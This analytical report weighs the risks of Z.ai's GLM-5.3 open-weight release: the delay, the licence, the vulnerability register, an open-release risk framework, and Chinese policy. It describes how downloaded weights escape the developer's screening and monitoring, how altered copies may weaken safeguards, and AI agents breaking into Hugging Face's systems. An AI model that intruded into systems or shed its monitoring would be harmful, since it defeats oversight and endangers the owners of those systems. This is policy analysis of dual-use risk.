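GLM-5.2 had a plain MIT licence, and so does Flash. The full GLM-5.3 has a licence of its own, which copies the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition. noze's *GLM-5.3* article on the licence describes how it works. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it meets both parts of a test:

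- It sells access to models in a way that gives customers real control over the inputs, settings or training data.
- It and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition does not apply to a company that builds the model into a particular product feature or only passes requests to someone else's servers. For nearly everyone else, the licence works like MIT, but the extra condition disqualifies it under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

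The clause seems unlikely to reduce hacking. The companies it covers are best able to monitor their customers and close accounts, while a criminal could rent the model from a smaller host or run a private copy, neither of which requires a review. The clause may also have a commercial purpose, since a giant cloud company could otherwise sell GLM-5.3 in competition with the company that trained it. Llama 2's special terms for the largest companies had a similar effect.

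### The safety work

Z.ai promised to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen list the protections it described at launch: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is reflected in the weights, so anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without the screening and monitoring systems.

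The trusted-access programme also could not restrict anyone who downloaded the model, unless Z.ai had first removed the most sensitive functions. Nothing suggests that it did, and the model card published with the weights lists the same cyber scores as at launch.

Z.ai said on release that it had spent an additional two weeks on comprehensive safety evaluation. It has published almost nothing about what the evaluation involved. The model card describes in detail how Z.ai ran its benchmarks, including which websites the model could reach, but gives no results from the safety evaluation. The technical report it cites is about an earlier model, GLM-5.

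Outsiders don't know which tests Z.ai ran, who ran them, what the security partners found or whether their findings changed anything. They also can't tell whether the published weights differ from the model customers were using on 14 August. KIberblick concluded on 29 August that nobody outside the company could judge what the delay had achieved. OpenAI had disclosed much more about its tests of gpt-oss a year earlier.

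Z.ai had also announced the approximate publication date before it finished the assessments. It could presumably have postponed the release after a bad result, but it didn't say what result would have led it to do so. The company met its deadline, but that is less reassuring for a safety test than it would be for a software launch.

Independent findings came too late to affect the decision. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the released safeguards were weak. Irregular's results and the Japanese assessment appeared in late October, about two months after the weights. Other people have uploaded modified versions of GLM-5.3 to Hugging Face, but the model's page does not show whether any of them weakens its safeguards.

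### Two weeks against four to seven months

One purpose of the delay was to give defenders time. AISI uses "preparation time" to mean the period when defenders have access to a closed model with a new hacking ability and attackers cannot yet download an equivalent. In July it estimated this period, the open-weight lag, at four to seven months.

Z.ai's 14-day delay lengthened the preparation time of four to seven months (about 122 to 213 days) by roughly 7 to 11 per cent. If the weights appeared on 25 August, the delay was 11 days and the increase was about 5 to 9 per cent.

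An estimate for GLM-5.3 itself is similar. The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber benchmarks into one scale, and in October it found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On that basis, the two-week delay added 7 or 8 per cent to that lag.

Attackers also had a partial substitute in Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Kimi K3 scored less than five points below GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, so the delay withheld little additional ability to trigger known bugs. It withheld more ability to build attacks, since GLM-5.3 completed almost three times as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3 in two hours.

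### What defenders could fix

At launch, Z.ai also opened a public register of software flaws that its models and partners had found. When noze read the register on 18 August, it held 2,436 findings in 269 projects, and 1,097 of the findings were rated high or critical. They included flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most servers, flaws in widely used VMware and Apache software, and one in code written 40 years ago.

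The model had help finding these. More than half came from one company, Clouditera Security, and several hundred more from laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the security firm Qi An Xin and a Tencent laboratory among the other testers. noze attributes the total more to a coordinated disclosure programme than to the model, which seems fair.

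Only 53 of the findings, about 2 per cent, were public by 18 August. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally means the software's maintainers know about a flaw but the public does not. Some may already have been fixed, but if none had, maintainers would have had to fix about 238 a day to finish by 28 August. The maintainers Z.ai had already warned got a head start of more than two weeks, because the search for these flaws began before the launch.

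To repair a flaw, somebody has to confirm that the report is genuine, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and publish a new version, which users then have to install. Confirming a report can take a lot of work. In one search described in the CyberGym paper, AI agents produced 759 crashes, and people checking them by hand found nine previously unknown flaws.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. The Firefox browser's code is public, so a fix can be visible before users receive the update that contains it, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases, and the model turned them into working attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). A fix rushed out during the two weeks would therefore have protected only the users who installed it quickly.

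The delay probably helped most where a large, well-staffed project received a specific report and could update its users' software automatically. It can't have helped a small hospital much. Z.ai's continuing programmes may eventually matter more to such organisations. The company launched OpenVuln, which uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model. Neither programme depended on withholding the weights, so both could continue after the release.

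### Who gains from the release

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement in a post and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. These facts don't make the warning wrong, and the later test results support at least its premise about GLM-5.3's skills.

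The same newsletter suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat. It cited the British and American test in July, in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on ExploitBench. That was reasonable evidence in August, but Kimi K3 was a weaker model. After Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, it is hard to argue that open-weight models can't build serious attacks.

Z.ai argued that a handful of closed companies should not control the best defensive tools. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". Hugging Face, for example, had turned to GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents because safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping. KIberblick mentions a similar case in August, when a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source maintainer's own software.

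*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) points out that open-weight models can be a much cheaper way for companies to search their systems for hidden bugs. Many small firms could neither get into Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations nor afford a security team.

KIberblick also doubts that the weights lowered the barrier for attackers by as much as the headlines implied. The full model needs about 1,500 gigabytes, and even the most heavily compressed version needs 217. A person with that much hardware could easily have afforded $20 for hosted access. This is a sensible point about amateurs, but it applies less to professional groups, which can afford the hardware and have good reason to want a model that no provider can monitor or switch off.

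The main disagreement is about speed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, citing his company's experience, argued that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They had this exchange before GLM-5.3 came out. The slow steps in repairing software support Papadatos's view in the short term, but they don't show who benefits once defenders have had the same tools for a year.

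### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. He took this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks. Wagner was not a disinterested observer, since his employer published its framework with Z.ai three months later and thanked him for his feedback on it.

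The framework covers only open-weight models at or near the frontier. It adapts earlier rules by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which often assumed a developer could still monitor or withdraw its model. Tse and colleagues kept the earlier "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of human control.

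To decide how close an open release comes to those lines, a developer considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and what oversight there is. With open weights, this could be almost anywhere.
- **Threat source:** who might cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do after a skilled group has fine-tuned it, which may be much more than it does on release.
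- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it, for example by repairing software quickly.

The first three determine how much risk the release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. An open model therefore reaches the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who uses it. The same model might also be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, if defences improved.

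The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | Release option |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips out the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions by the developer and by hosting platforms | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers or approved users, or offer hosted access while deciding about the weights |
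| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release; if the weights are already public, help others to limit the damage |

This is more useful than the Partnership on AI's two paragraphs on open frontier models, since it connects a level of risk to a type of release. Its weak point is how developers determine that level. Tse and colleagues want them to weigh the four dimensions together in a "holistic judgment" but give no numbers or formula, so two careful developers could choose different zones for the same model.

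Resilience is especially hard to judge because the framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every country at once. A model that American banks can withstand may overwhelm a clinic in a poorer country. Few powerful models would qualify as green if they were judged by the resilience of the least prepared country, but using the best prepared country as the standard would leave the others to bear the risk.

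The text drew on two workshops. Concordia AI co-hosted both, one at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris and the other, with the research organisation FAR.AI, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. The framework acknowledges the participants without naming them, so it is hard to know how many open-source developers took part or what they asked for.

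### Which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in

Tse and colleagues use the GLM-5.3 release to illustrate how to choose between types of access, but they don't assign it to a zone. During the two weeks, Z.ai treated it as a yellow model by working with security partners, offering hosted access and keeping the weights private. Then it published everything, which is the option for green models.

One explanation is that the safety work moved the model from yellow to green. Z.ai would then need to show that even a maliciously altered copy posed an acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test such copies before any open release of this kind, but neither they nor Z.ai report such a test for GLM-5.3. The alternative is that the yellow zone permits a staged release that ends with public weights. The yellow zone would then affect only the timing of a release, and a company could comply by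 waiting two weeks.

Green looks hard to defend on the four dimensions. Anyone with enough computer memory could run the model, and a professional team could share an altered copy. The model's ability to build attacks had more than doubled in about two months, and thousands of reported flaws were still under embargo. But Z.ai could argue that the closed models remained clearly better at exploitation and that free access would strengthen defenders.

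The framework also recommends more testing for models that match the closed frontier than for those well below it. GLM-5.3 could fit either description, because it was level with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but more than 20 points behind both on ExploitBench. A developer that wanted to do less testing could choose the benchmark on which its model was further behind.

Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so the company helped write the standard by which people will judge its releases. It published the framework after GLM-5.3, so that release could hardly fail as an example. But developers know things about their own models that outsiders don't, and the framework is in places stricter than what Z.ai is known to have done, particularly on testing altered copies. The next large GLM release will be a better test because Z.ai will have had the framework beforehand.

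### The Chinese state's part

There is no public sign that Chinese officials asked for the delay, set its length or chose the partners. The government's influence on the framework is easier to see, since the framework cites the call for shared rules from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues attribute this advice to the second version of the committee's AI safety guidance but refer readers to the third, dated 14 September 2026. If the advice was new in the third version, it came after the release of GLM-5.3's weights and can't have affected it. Either way, the advice is a recommendation and doesn't specify a test that a model must pass before publication.

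China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed open source at the Shanghai conference in July. He then stressed the need to strengthen risk awareness and "ensure security and controllability", and called for better protection against loss of control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that some observers took the endorsement as support for publishing weights whatever the risk and overlooked the emphasis on security. Chinese policy has long paired the two ideas, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on development and security.

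Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models benefit China considerably. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to young companies, and undercut American firms that charge more. They also suit developers that cannot get enough chips to serve every customer.

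Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the most capable models need expensive hardware and the authorities already monitor how people in China get online and communicate. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is a more plausible reason to end it. He wrote on 17 August, before the GLM-5.3 weights were public, and his evidence that officials were calm included the July tests that had found Kimi K3 well behind the American models. Z.ai's register lists flaws in software that Chinese companies and agencies presumably also use, and attackers anywhere can now run the model that helped to find them.
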